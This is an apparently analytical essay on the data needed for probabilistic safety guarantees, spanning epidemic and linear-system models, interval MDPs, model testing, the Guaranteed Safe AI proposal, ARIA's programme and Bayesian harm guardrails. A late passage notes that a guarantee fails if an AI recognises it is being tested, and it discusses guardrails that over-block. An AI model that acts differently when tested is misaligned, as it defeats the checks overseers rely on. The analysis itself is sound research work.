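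Both estimates are still useful as part of the error score. The analyst divides each error by the predicted spread at that input and calibrates the ratio. If the 99th percentile of the ratio is 4, a predicted spread of 1 cm gives a radius of 4 cm, and a spread of 3 cm gives 12 cm. The sets are wider where the predicted spread is larger, and conformal prediction ensures the average coverage. Nath and colleagues use a learned error covariance this way for the arm task and explicitly do not assume that it is accurate. A good spread estimate can bring coverage closer to 99% in each kind of situation, but the guarantee holds only on average. If the model underestimates its error beside the walkway, the misses will concentrate there.

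## Using scientific models with few parameters

A neural world model has to learn how a system behaves from data. For many physical and biological systems, scientists already have the equations and lack only a few constants, such as a mass, a friction coefficient or an infection rate. An analyst who trusts the equations needs to estimate only these constants, so the amount of data needed depends on the number of constants, not the number of states. But the guarantee holds only if the equations are right.

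### From case counts to a range of outcomes

Suppose a disease spreads through a city of 1.4 million people. Each state consists of the number of susceptible people and the number of infected people, so there are about a trillion states. A full table would need a separate distribution for each one, but the simplest infection model has only two constants, γ and β. Each day, an infected person recovers with probability γ and, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infects β others on average.

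Health workers follow infected people for a total of 16,000 person-days and record 3,200 new infections and 1,600 recoveries, which gives estimates of β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. With the 1% chance of error split between the two constants, the normal approximation gives intervals of 0.2 ± 0.010 for β and 0.1 ± 0.007 for γ. The two intervals form a rectangle of possible values, called a parameter region. Each point in it fixes every transition probability in the trillion-state model, so the region defines an uncertainty set for the whole model.

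The analyst then works out what the region implies for the future. If 100 people are infected today, the average number infected on day 30 is

100 × (1 + β − γ)³⁰

The predicted number infected on day 30 rises with β and falls with γ, so its extremes lie at two corners of the rectangle. The lowest value is about 1,090 and the highest about 2,760, while the estimated constants give 1,740. Chance widens the range further, because even with exact constants the number infected would have a standard deviation of about 275, which more data can't reduce. In models where the output doesn't consistently rise or fall with each constant, the worst constants may lie inside the region, so the analyst has to search all of it.

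Small errors in the constants add up over time, as errors in a table of transitions do. Predicting the average on day 30 to within 5% takes about 1.3 million person-days of data. About 570,000 are enough if the analyst estimates β − γ directly, because the prediction depends only on that difference. A city with ten times as many people has a hundred times as many states but needs no more data.

### Learning a linear system

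Engineers often describe machines and buildings with linear equations. The state is a list of n numbers, such as positions, speeds or temperatures, and changes according to

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Hw_t

where u is the control input, w is random noise, and A, B and H are matrices of constants. There are infinitely many states, but A has only n² entries.

Simchowitz and colleagues proved in 2018 how much data the least-squares method needs. This method picks the matrices that predict the recorded steps with the smallest squared error. Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, restate the bound for noise that acts equally on all n numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in A is at most ε after a single run of

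N ≥ cσ²/(λε²) · [n ln(n/δ) + ln det(Γ_N Γ_k⁻¹)]

steps. Here c is a constant, σ² is the variance of the noise, and k is a fixed number of steps much smaller than N. The matrix Γ_k, called the controllability Gramian, measures how strongly noise and inputs move the state in each direction within k steps. Its smallest eigenvalue λ belongs to the direction in which they move it least. With this noise, λ is at least σ², so the data needed grow roughly as n/ε², apart from logarithms. The growth is with n instead of n² because every step provides n measurements.

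*Sample Complexity Lower Bounds for Linear System Identification* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2019) proves lower bounds on the number of samples needed to identify individual systems, not just the worst system in a class. For many systems, least squares matches these bounds.

The good rate no longer holds if noise and inputs reach only part of the system. One example is a row of rooms in which each room slightly warms the one before it, and random disturbances act only on the first and last rooms. To learn how the second room affects the first, the analyst needs the second room's temperature to vary. That variation starts in the last room and weakens at every wall. If each wall halves it, each extra room divides the variance there by four, so the analyst needs four times as much data.

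Tsiamis and Pappas prove that no method avoids this growth. For some systems with a chain of this kind, learning A takes at least

4^(n−3) · ln(1/δ) / (3ε²)

steps. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the formula gives 250 million steps for 10 rooms and 264 trillion for 20. If the links can be arbitrarily weak, no finite amount of data is enough for every system in the class.

The number of links between a source of variation and the most distant state affects the data needed more than n does. Tsiamis and Pappas prove an upper bound on the data needed that is exponential in this number, known as the controllability index, and polynomial in n when the index stays small. In their simulations, the data needed appeared to grow exponentially when inputs entered a chain only at its end, or only at its end and middle. It grew much more slowly when inputs entered at every second state. An owner can therefore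 reduce the data needed by adding heaters. Stronger inputs at the end of the chain also help, but their energy may have to grow exponentially with the chain's length.

These lower bounds are for estimating the whole matrix, which a certificate may not require. The second room's temperature barely varies, which makes its influence hard to measure but also means that an error in that entry hardly affects predictions under the same conditions. The error could matter a great deal once someone installs a heater there. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (2022) shows that learning a good controller can also be exponentially hard, even over long runs.

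### Known equations with unknown noise

An analyst may know a system's constants but not the distribution of its noise, as when an engineer knows a drone's mass and motors exactly but not how the wind will push it. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) turns such a system into an interval MDP. It divides the continuous state space into cells and defines each action as aiming for the centre of a chosen cell. An action is available in a cell only if the controls are strong enough to reach the target centre from every point in that cell.

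Wherever the system starts, it lands on d + w, where d is the target point and w is the noise. The analyst can therefore reuse one set of noise samples for the entire grid by shifting the samples to each target and counting how many fall in each cell.

A finer grid has more probabilities to bound, so each gets a smaller share of the permitted chance of error. This is the only statistical reason that keeping the same margin takes more data. By Hoeffding's inequality, bounding a million different probabilities to within 0.01 at 99% joint confidence takes about 96,000 noise samples, and bounding a trillion takes about 165,000. However, as in a full table, a fixed margin is less informative when each probability is smaller.

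Badings and colleagues tested the method on a satellite that has to dock with another while avoiding a third. Six numbers describe its state, and the grid had 158,125 cells. From 3,200 noise samples, they built a model with 339 million transitions. At 95% confidence, it guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.56, compared with 0.74 in simulation. With 20,000 samples, the model had 560 million transitions and no longer fitted in 64 gigabytes of memory, so they had to merge states with similar values.

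In a second test, Badings and colleagues simulated a drone flying through turbulence. When they treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities, the predicted success rate was much higher than the rate in simulated flights. The bounds computed from probability intervals stayed below the simulated rate and reached the required 0.75 with 3,200 samples.

Two details weaken the formal guarantees. In the drone test, each interval had a 1% chance of error, so with many thousands of intervals, the union bound gives no guarantee for the whole model. Properly splitting a total error probability across the intervals would take roughly twice as many samples. The method also assigns probability 0 to any cell that no shifted sample reached. Real noise may reach such a cell, so a strict certificate has to count the combined probability of all these cells as failure.

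The noise must also have the same distribution everywhere and at all times. If gusts are stronger near a building, samples from open air don't apply there.

*Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (Coppola, Peruffo and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the condition on the controls by letting an action aim for any of several neighbouring cells. The intervals cover all of these targets. This produced usable models on coarse grids where the earlier method had no available actions. The table shows the results for a system with two coordinates, with 20,000 noise samples each time.

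| Grid | Cells | Transitions | Upper limit on the chance that some interval is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 × 11 | 121 | 1,907 | 0.0006 |
| 15 × 15 | 225 | 5,592 | 0.002 |
| 18 × 18 | 324 | 26,511 | 0.01 |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 52,580 | 0.03 |
| 22 × 22 | 484 | 90,896 | 0.05 |

With four times as many cells, the model had 48 times as many transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 23% more samples would bring the error limit for the finest grid back to 0.0006 with intervals of the same width. The main obstacle is computation, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into 20 parts gives 400 cells for a system with two coordinates, 64 million for six and about 10 trillion for ten.

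An analyst may be unsure of both the noise and the constants. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone whose mass lies somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Each noise sample leads to a box of possible next states instead of a single point. The lower bound on a cell's probability is based only on boxes that lie entirely inside the cell, while the upper bound is based on every box that touches it. When the researchers ignored the uncertainty about the mass, the drone fell short of its guaranteed success rate from 6% of starting states at the extreme masses. When they used the boxes, it met the guaranteed rate from every starting state.

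The researchers assumed the mass range, but an analyst could estimate it from data and reserve part of the permitted error for that estimate. More noise samples don't shrink the boxes, so only better knowledge of the mass can remove the part of the uncertainty that comes from it.

### When the equations are wrong

A confidence region for the constants is valid only if some choice of constants makes the equations true. The textbook equation for a pendulum, for example, assumes that the period doesn't depend on the size of the swing, but a real pendulum takes about 7% longer for swings of 60° than for small ones. If an analyst fits the equation to 60° swings, more data narrows the interval around a period that is about 7% too long for small swings. After about seven small swings, the model predicts that the pendulum is on the opposite side from where it is.

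The usual remedy is a discrepancy term, an unknown correction that the analyst adds to the equations at each step. In their work on uncertain mass, Badings and colleagues include one as a disturbance that can take any value in a fixed set. They use it for a building with five rooms and ten state variables. Because the building is too large for a single grid, they model each room separately and treat its neighbours' influence as the disturbance. A discrepancy of at most D per step can accumulate, but good feedback control keeps the total bounded, as it does for conformal sets.

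The amount of data needed to find a valid D again grows with the dimension of the state space. Suppose each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, and the discrepancy changes by at most 0.05 when no coordinate changes by more than 0.05. To know the discrepancy to within 0.05 everywhere, the analyst needs a measurement within 0.05 of every state in each coordinate, which takes 10 positions per coordinate. That is a million measurement points for six coordinates and 10 billion for ten. If the measurements are noisy, each point must be measured repeatedly.

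**Hybrid models** keep the equations and train a neural network to predict what they miss. This can take much less data if the missing part is small and smooth. If it changes a tenth as fast as the full dynamics, the measurement points can be ten times as far apart, so a system with four coordinates needs only one ten-thousandth as many. But the limit on how fast the missing part changes has to come from knowledge of the system, because the network can be smooth even when the real error isn't.

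Recent work on fully unknown dynamics relies on the same kind of limit. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds interval MDPs from noisy observations and an upper bound on how fast the next state can change with the current one. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) also assumes that noise affects each coordinate independently. On test systems that included a robot with four coordinates, this assumption raised the guaranteed success probability by up to 25 percentage points and reduced memory use by a factor of up to 23.

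Some constants are hard to identify even when the equations are right. If the city's health workers record only the number of infected people, the early growth curve determines β − γ but not the separate values. A β of 0.2 with a γ of 0.1 gives the same average growth as 0.4 with 0.3. But if nothing slows the disease, about 80% of the city eventually catches it in the first case and 45% in the second. The parameter region is a long, thin strip. A verifier who takes the worst case over the whole strip still gets a valid answer, but one who picks the best-fitting point may be far off. The ambiguity doesn't matter for properties that depend only on β − γ, such as the average number infected next week.

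In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, it grows a billionfold in 30 steps. Predicting the path one step further then requires estimating the model's constants twice as accurately, which takes about four times as much data. Probabilities can be easier to predict than paths. The coupling argument behind the 100-step rule requires only that the model's distribution for each single step be nearly right. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an error of up to 0.00125σ in every one-step prediction changes the probability of any event within 100 steps by at most 0.05, even if the system is chaotic. The allowed error is proportional to σ, so this requirement is strict when the noise is weak.

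### Testing a proposed model

An analyst who already has a complete model, whether from a physicist or an AI, can test it instead of learning one from scratch. Learning a distribution over S outcomes to within ε takes on the order of S/ε² samples. *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) reports that deciding whether the distribution equals a proposed one or differs from it by more than ε takes only about √S/ε² samples.

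The saving is easiest to see when the proposed model makes 1,000 outcomes equally likely. The analyst draws 4,470 samples and counts the pairs with the same outcome. There are about 10 million pairs, so the model predicts 10,000 matches, give or take 100. Any distribution at an L1 distance of 0.1 or more from the proposed one produces at least 100 extra matches on average. A few times as many samples make the difference clear, although most individual probabilities remain poorly known.

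If the test accepts the model, the L1 ball of radius ε around it is a valid uncertainty set at the test's confidence level. But the test may reject a model that is only slightly wrong, as most scientific models are. A test that reliably accepts every model within, say, ε/2 of the true distribution needs far more data. For a fixed ε, the number of samples it needs grows as S/ln S, almost as fast as the number needed to learn the distribution.

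For Markov chains, Wolfer and Kontorovich use one long run. Their test first checks that the run visits each state about as often as the proposed model predicts, then tests the distribution of next states from each one. The number of steps needed is on the order of

(1/π*) · max{√S/ε², t_mix}

where π* is again the share of time in the rarest state and t_mix is the number of steps the chain takes to mix. Learning the chain replaces √S with S. For the test, both π* and t_mix describe the proposed chain, so the analyst can calculate the length of the run before collecting any data.

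The table below shows how much data is needed for ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It assumes that the chain visits all states equally often and mixes quickly.

| Task | S = 1,000 | S = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Learn one distribution | 1 billion samples | 10¹⁸ samples |
| Test one distribution | 32 million samples | 10¹² samples |
| Learn a whole chain from one run | 10¹² steps | 10³⁰ steps |
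| Test a whole chain from one run | 32 billion steps | 10²⁴ steps |

Testing reduces the data needed by a factor of 32 with 1,000 states and by a factor of a million with a trillion states. The reduction is much smaller when each state has few successors. For a robot that can end up in five equally likely places, the data needed scales with √5 instead of 5, so testing needs roughly half as much.

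Testing takes even less data with a weaker notion of distance. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) measures how quickly whole runs of two chains become distinguishable. According to Wolfer and Kontorovich, the paper's test needs about S/ε steps plus the time the chain takes to reach its states. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.001, the first part is a million steps, though ε has a different meaning here. The test requires symmetric chains, in which a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, so it doesn't suit a robot that drives towards a goal. The distance is also zero whenever two chains share an identical isolated part, however much they differ elsewhere.

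None of these tests can check the infection model in every state. An epidemic that lasts a year passes through at most a few hundred of the city's trillion states. Health workers can compare the model's predictions with the case counts in those states, but for the others they have to rely on the theory and data from other epidemics.

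## Judging whether the guarantees can reach guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI would extend proofs like the one for the warehouse robot to AI systems that act in homes, hospitals and power grids. The model would have to cover far more than 1,000 states. Whether there is enough data depends on how much structure engineers can establish in the part of the world the AI affects.

### What the proposal asks for

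*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components of guaranteed-safe AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that designs DNA sequences, for example, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease, and the verifier would check that each sequence's risk stays below a set limit.

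The definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate what can happen. A learned uncertainty set meets this condition if it contains the true system.

The model must also represent both ordinary (Bayesian) uncertainty, which has probabilities attached, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify particular probabilities and the model contains only a set of possibilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people's behaviour as Knightian, by allowing a set of behaviours for each person and verifying the specification for all of them. In the warehouse, the model would allow a worker to step into any neighbouring cell at any time. The owner then needs no data on workers, but the robot can pass them only if it can always stop in time.

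The paper grades world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The last column below adds what a guarantee at each level would have to be based on.

| Level | World model | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | Nothing explicit |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Measured prediction errors, which conformal methods bound only on average |
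| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that people have made | Data, and the assumption that a good model is among the candidates |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Knowledge of the structure, and data for the constants |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Physics, and measurements of the starting conditions |
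| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Logic |

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models, such as epidemic simulators, at Level 4 or 5. This doesn't fit their own list of levels, because nobody derives an epidemic simulator from physical laws. Level 3 seems closer. Even a Level 4 model needs data because, as they note, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that don't follow from physics alone.

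### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on this approach. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to develop quantitative safety guarantees for the programme's applications. The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped the competition for a dedicated machine learning team because he expected general AI models to acquire many of the needed skills anyway.

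*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, describes the new plan. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to an open-source toolkit for modelling and proof, and it no longer counts on early international agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. The toolkit should eventually handle continuous state spaces and both kinds of uncertainty, and the programme ends in 2027.

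ARIA now prioritises cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects with £22 million in funding will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but existing projects continue.

This shift avoids much of the data problem. A proof about a program starts from the rules of its programming language and processor, which engineers can write down rather than estimate from trials. Learned probabilities have supported guarantees for small simulated systems far simpler than a hospital or a power grid, such as the docking satellite with six state variables.

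### A budget for 100 binary variables

Suppose a control room oversees 100 machines, each either running or failed, and chooses one of 10 actions at each step. The network has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, states. For 100 steps, a tolerance of 0.05 and 99% confidence, Weissman's formula gives 2 × 10⁶⁷ as the number of transitions needed to learn the full table. Even trying each state-action pair once would take a simulator 400 trillion years at a billion trials per second. Naming the property in advance removes only one of the formula's two factors of S, the number of states, so learning the full table is still infeasible.

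If the network is factored and each machine has only a few parents, the amount of data needed becomes feasible to collect. The table uses the method that adds divergences and assumes that every combination of parent values and action occurs equally often.

| Parents per machine | Unknown probabilities | Transitions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 230 billion |
| 6 | 64,000 | 2.1 trillion |
| 10 | 1 million | 39 trillion |
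| 20 | 1 billion | 55,000 trillion |

With three parents, one network making a transition per second would need about 7,200 years to collect the data, while 10,000 identical networks would need about nine months.

Even with enough data, the usual proof method is infeasible in a large state space because its backward calculation visits every state. The verifier instead needs a certificate, a compact mathematical object that implies the property and can be checked with little computation. Ammann proposes that AI search for certificates, including neural ones, and that a small trusted program check them.

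A simple certificate can also reduce the data needed. Suppose all machines start running, and the owner wants to know the chance of 50 or more failures within 100 steps. If each machine's failure probability is at most 0.001 per step in every situation, the expected number of failures is at most 100 machines × 100 steps × 0.001 = 10. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 50 or more failures is then at most 10/50, or 20%.

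If the machines also fail independently given the current state, there is a stronger certificate. It assigns each run the value 5^F, where F is the number of failures so far. Each step multiplies the average value by at most (1 + 4 × 0.001)¹⁰⁰, or about e^0.4, so the average grows by a factor of at most e^40 over 100 steps. A run with 50 or more failures has a value of at least 5⁵⁰, or about e^80.5. The probability of such a run is therefore at most e^−40.5, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

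Both certificates require only an upper limit on each failure probability. If the true probabilities are at most 0.0005, about 320,000 observations of each of the 8,000 distributions are enough to confirm the limit of 0.001. Collecting them takes 25 million transitions, about 1/9,000 of the number needed to learn the factored model.

### What must hold for the finite figure

Someone has to establish several facts about the network before relying on these budgets:

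- The list of parents is complete. If the analyst has to find three parents among 100 variables, the bound by Chakraborty and Stone replaces a factor of 8 with about 76 billion. The list therefore has to come mainly from wiring diagrams and other engineering knowledge.
- The machines have no unrecorded common cause of failure, which tests on pairs of machines can miss.
- The 100 variables contain everything that affects what happens next. Heat that builds up without a sensor would break this condition.
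- The data cover every combination of parent values and action. If one pattern of parent values occurs in only one step in 10,000, the full factored budget rises from 230 billion to 290 trillion transitions.
- The sensors record the states correctly. For the full model, the chance of any wrong label in a transition must stay below 0.0005. A transition has 200 labels, so each can be wrong at most about once in 400,000 readings if all are equally reliable.
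- The probabilities stay the same after data collection ends, or the set allows for the change.

The independence assumption can account for almost all of a guarantee's apparent strength. Suppose a shared power supply cuts out with probability 0.0005 per step and stops every machine. Each machine can still satisfy the limit of 0.001, but the chance of a mass failure within 100 steps is 4.9%. That is within the 20% bound, which doesn't assume independence, but far above the bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which does.

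A supply that fails this often would show up in the logs, but a shared fault with a probability of one in a billion per step probably would not. That fault would make mass failure more than ten billion times as likely as the stronger certificate allows. If 25 million transitions contain no shared fault, and its probability is the same in every state, the data limit that probability to about two in 100,000 per run at 99% confidence, and any stronger claim has to come from knowledge of the machinery.

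### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics such as Andrew Dickson hold that nobody can model the physical world well enough for this kind of guarantee. The data budget partly supports this objection, because people, bodies and economies have many interacting parts, and nobody has a full list of those parts and how they connect.

Proponents answer first that many useful guarantees don't need a model of the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. This answer is convincing for narrow devices with few parts and known connections. It doesn't extend to a general-purpose assistant, whose specification might have to define harm in any situation.

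For larger domains, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that language models write each model as a probabilistic program, which people would then review. These programs state the variables and their connections in readable code, so reviewers could notice without any data that a model leaves out a power supply. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that predictive accuracy is likely to be a main challenge for this method. Data alone can't replace the review, since even testing one proposed distribution over 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes to within 0.001 would take about 10²¹ samples.

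A coarse abstraction reduces the number of states by grouping them. It is sound if every possible behaviour of the real system has a counterpart in the smaller model, in which case a proof that the smaller model is safe also holds for the real system. But grouping states makes the risk estimates pessimistic. Suppose the robot crosses a zone of the warehouse in 20 steps and passes one cell where it has a 5% chance of drifting into the walkway. A model that treats the zone as a single state must allow a 5% chance at every step, so its worst-case probability of drifting is 64%, although the true figure is 5%.

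Run-time monitoring compares what happens with what the model predicts and hands control to a backup system if they disagree. It can detect a changed environment, but only after enough evidence. If the true drift probability is 0.10 instead of the certified 0.05, a betting test with a 1% false alarm rate needs about 220 fast moves beside the walkway to detect the difference, during which the robot would drift into the walkway about 22 times. Monitoring works better when harmless events, such as small slips, give early warning. The backup needs its own guarantee, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, isn't safe.

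Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general claim that the world is too complex by arguing that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a property that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A critic can accept this formula and still doubt that the result will be useful, because a 95% guarantee over a year at one step per second requires ε to be below about 1.6 in a billion.

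They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before the next period. This makes each proof shorter and lets the verifier use new observations, but the risk still accumulates across periods. If each of ten periods has an independent 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 40%.

Another reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, the world must be one that can be modeled accurately. Such an AI would show that useful prediction is possible, but a verifier has to bound the results of everything the AI might do, in a form that people can check. The AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chose, and it can correct errors as it goes.

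Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, but some assumptions are stronger than others. The 1,060 test runs for the robot require no list of states or parents, but they do require the test conditions to match real use. That assumption fails if people behave differently around the machine or an AI recognises that it is being tested. A world model can cover such changes only if someone includes them.

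The strength of the proponents' case therefore depends on the domain. It is strong where engineers design most of the system and can inspect its connections. For open-ended human settings, Ammann's thesis itself allows for a weaker aim, suggesting that verifiers may need to check scientific models in fields such as epidemiology and macroeconomics for consistency instead of correctness.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

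Some approaches try to give guarantees without identifying a complete true model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with a finite or countably infinite list of theories about the world. Each theory has a prior probability, which the system updates as data arrive. A guardrail blocks an action if a sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. The guarantee still requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero.

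When the data are independent samples from a fixed distribution, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough data, this theory's estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. Their proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and they state that they do not handle the rate of convergence.

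An acting agent's data are not independent, so they prove a second result:

1. Sort the theories from most to least probable, given the data.
2. Keep each theory whose probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories above it.
3. Use the highest harm estimate among the theories that remain.

If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the remaining set contains the true theory at every step, and the harm estimate is a valid upper limit from the start. The remaining set is then like a confidence sequence over whole theories.

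The theorem gives no rate at which the set shrinks, but we can estimate one roughly. With N equally likely theories, a wrong one drops out after about ln(N/δ)/d observations, where d is the log-likelihood it loses per observation. An L1 error of 0.001 can make d as small as 0.0000005. At 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), removing such a theory takes about 37 million observations if there are a million candidates, and about 22 trillion if every setting of a million 16-bit parameters is a candidate.

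Some wrong theories stay in the uncertainty set no matter how much data is collected. One theory might define harm as actual harm, and another as harm that the sensors record. While the sensors work, both predict the same data. Keeping both makes the guardrail more likely to block tampering with the sensors, but it may also block harmless actions forever.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated choice among 10 actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. The test used 1,024 candidate reward vectors and episodes of at most 25 steps. With α close to 0, the guardrail prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action. With α close to 1, it often underestimated the harm of dangerous actions. The theorem's 99% guarantee requires α below about 0.00001 in this test, which is in the range where the guardrail rejects almost every action.

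The threshold for a single action also has to account for the number of actions the system will take. If every action carries a 10% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm over 25 actions is 93%. Bengio and colleagues list other problems to solve before practical use, including how to limit overcaution and how to allow for errors when a neural network approximates the probabilities.

### Regret bounds for partial models

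Infra-Bayesianism, associated with Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, replaces each complete theory with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. A hypothesis might be only that the robot's drift probability lies between 0.02 and 0.08. The hypothesis remains true even if the true probability changes within that range on every move, including in response to the robot's choices.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions, each with an unknown credal set of outcomes. The learner knows the class of hypotheses that links actions to sets. Regret is how far the learner's reward falls short of the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees in the worst case. If driving fast causes drift with probability 0.02 to 0.08, the guaranteed benchmark over 1,000 moves is 920 successes. A learner that gets 920 has no regret,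 even when conditions would have allowed 980.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this standard is easier to meet than matching the best hypothesis in hindsight. The standard suits safety, where the owner cares about the robot's guaranteed performance, but meeting it is little evidence of how well the robot does in good conditions.

Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for certain hypothesis classes that loosely resemble linear models, and lower bounds for special cases. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), by Appel and Kosoy, includes hypotheses that describe only one recommended action in each state and step. For that action, the hypothesis guarantees that the reward plus a value assigned to the next state has at least a certain average. For any other action, it allows every outcome. Such a hypothesis can be true even if nobody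 could write down a complete model of the system.

A regret bound is still a weak basis for a safety certificate. Suppose the bound on total regret after T moves is 10√T. After a million moves, the average shortfall is at most 1%, but the total loss can still equal 10,000 failures. Most of these could occur early, while the learner is finding out which actions are dangerous. A certificate needs either a limit on the probability of harm, established before deployment, or a safe way to learn. The hypothesis class must also contain a true credal set, and if that set is too broad, the guaranteed value may be useless.

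### A checklist for a claimed guarantee

The first step in judging whether a guarantee needs too much data is to calculate how much the full table would need. If the guarantee uses far less, the difference must come from its target or its assumptions. The table below applies the checklist to the 100-machine network and the certificate with the 20% limit.

| Item | What the claim should state | The 100-machine network |
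|---|---|---|
| Target | The exact property, and whether it covers one policy or all | Fewer than 50 failures, under any policy |
| Accuracy | Which quantity has an error limit, and at what joint confidence | Each failure probability is at most 0.001, at 99% confidence |
| Horizon | The number of steps, and how errors grow with it | 100 steps; at 500 steps the limit rises from 20% to 100% |
| Structure assumed | Every fact that replaces data | Three known parents per machine; independence is needed only for the stronger certificate |
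| How it was tested | Who checked each assumption, and how small an error the check could detect | Engineers check the wiring; 25 million transitions can limit shared faults to about two in 100,000 runs |
| Distribution covered | The starting states, environments and policies to which the claim applies | All machines start running, and conditions stay the same |
| Total samples | All data, including rare situations and checks on the assumptions | 25 million transitions with even coverage; 32 billion if one pattern of parent values occurs in one step in 10,000 |
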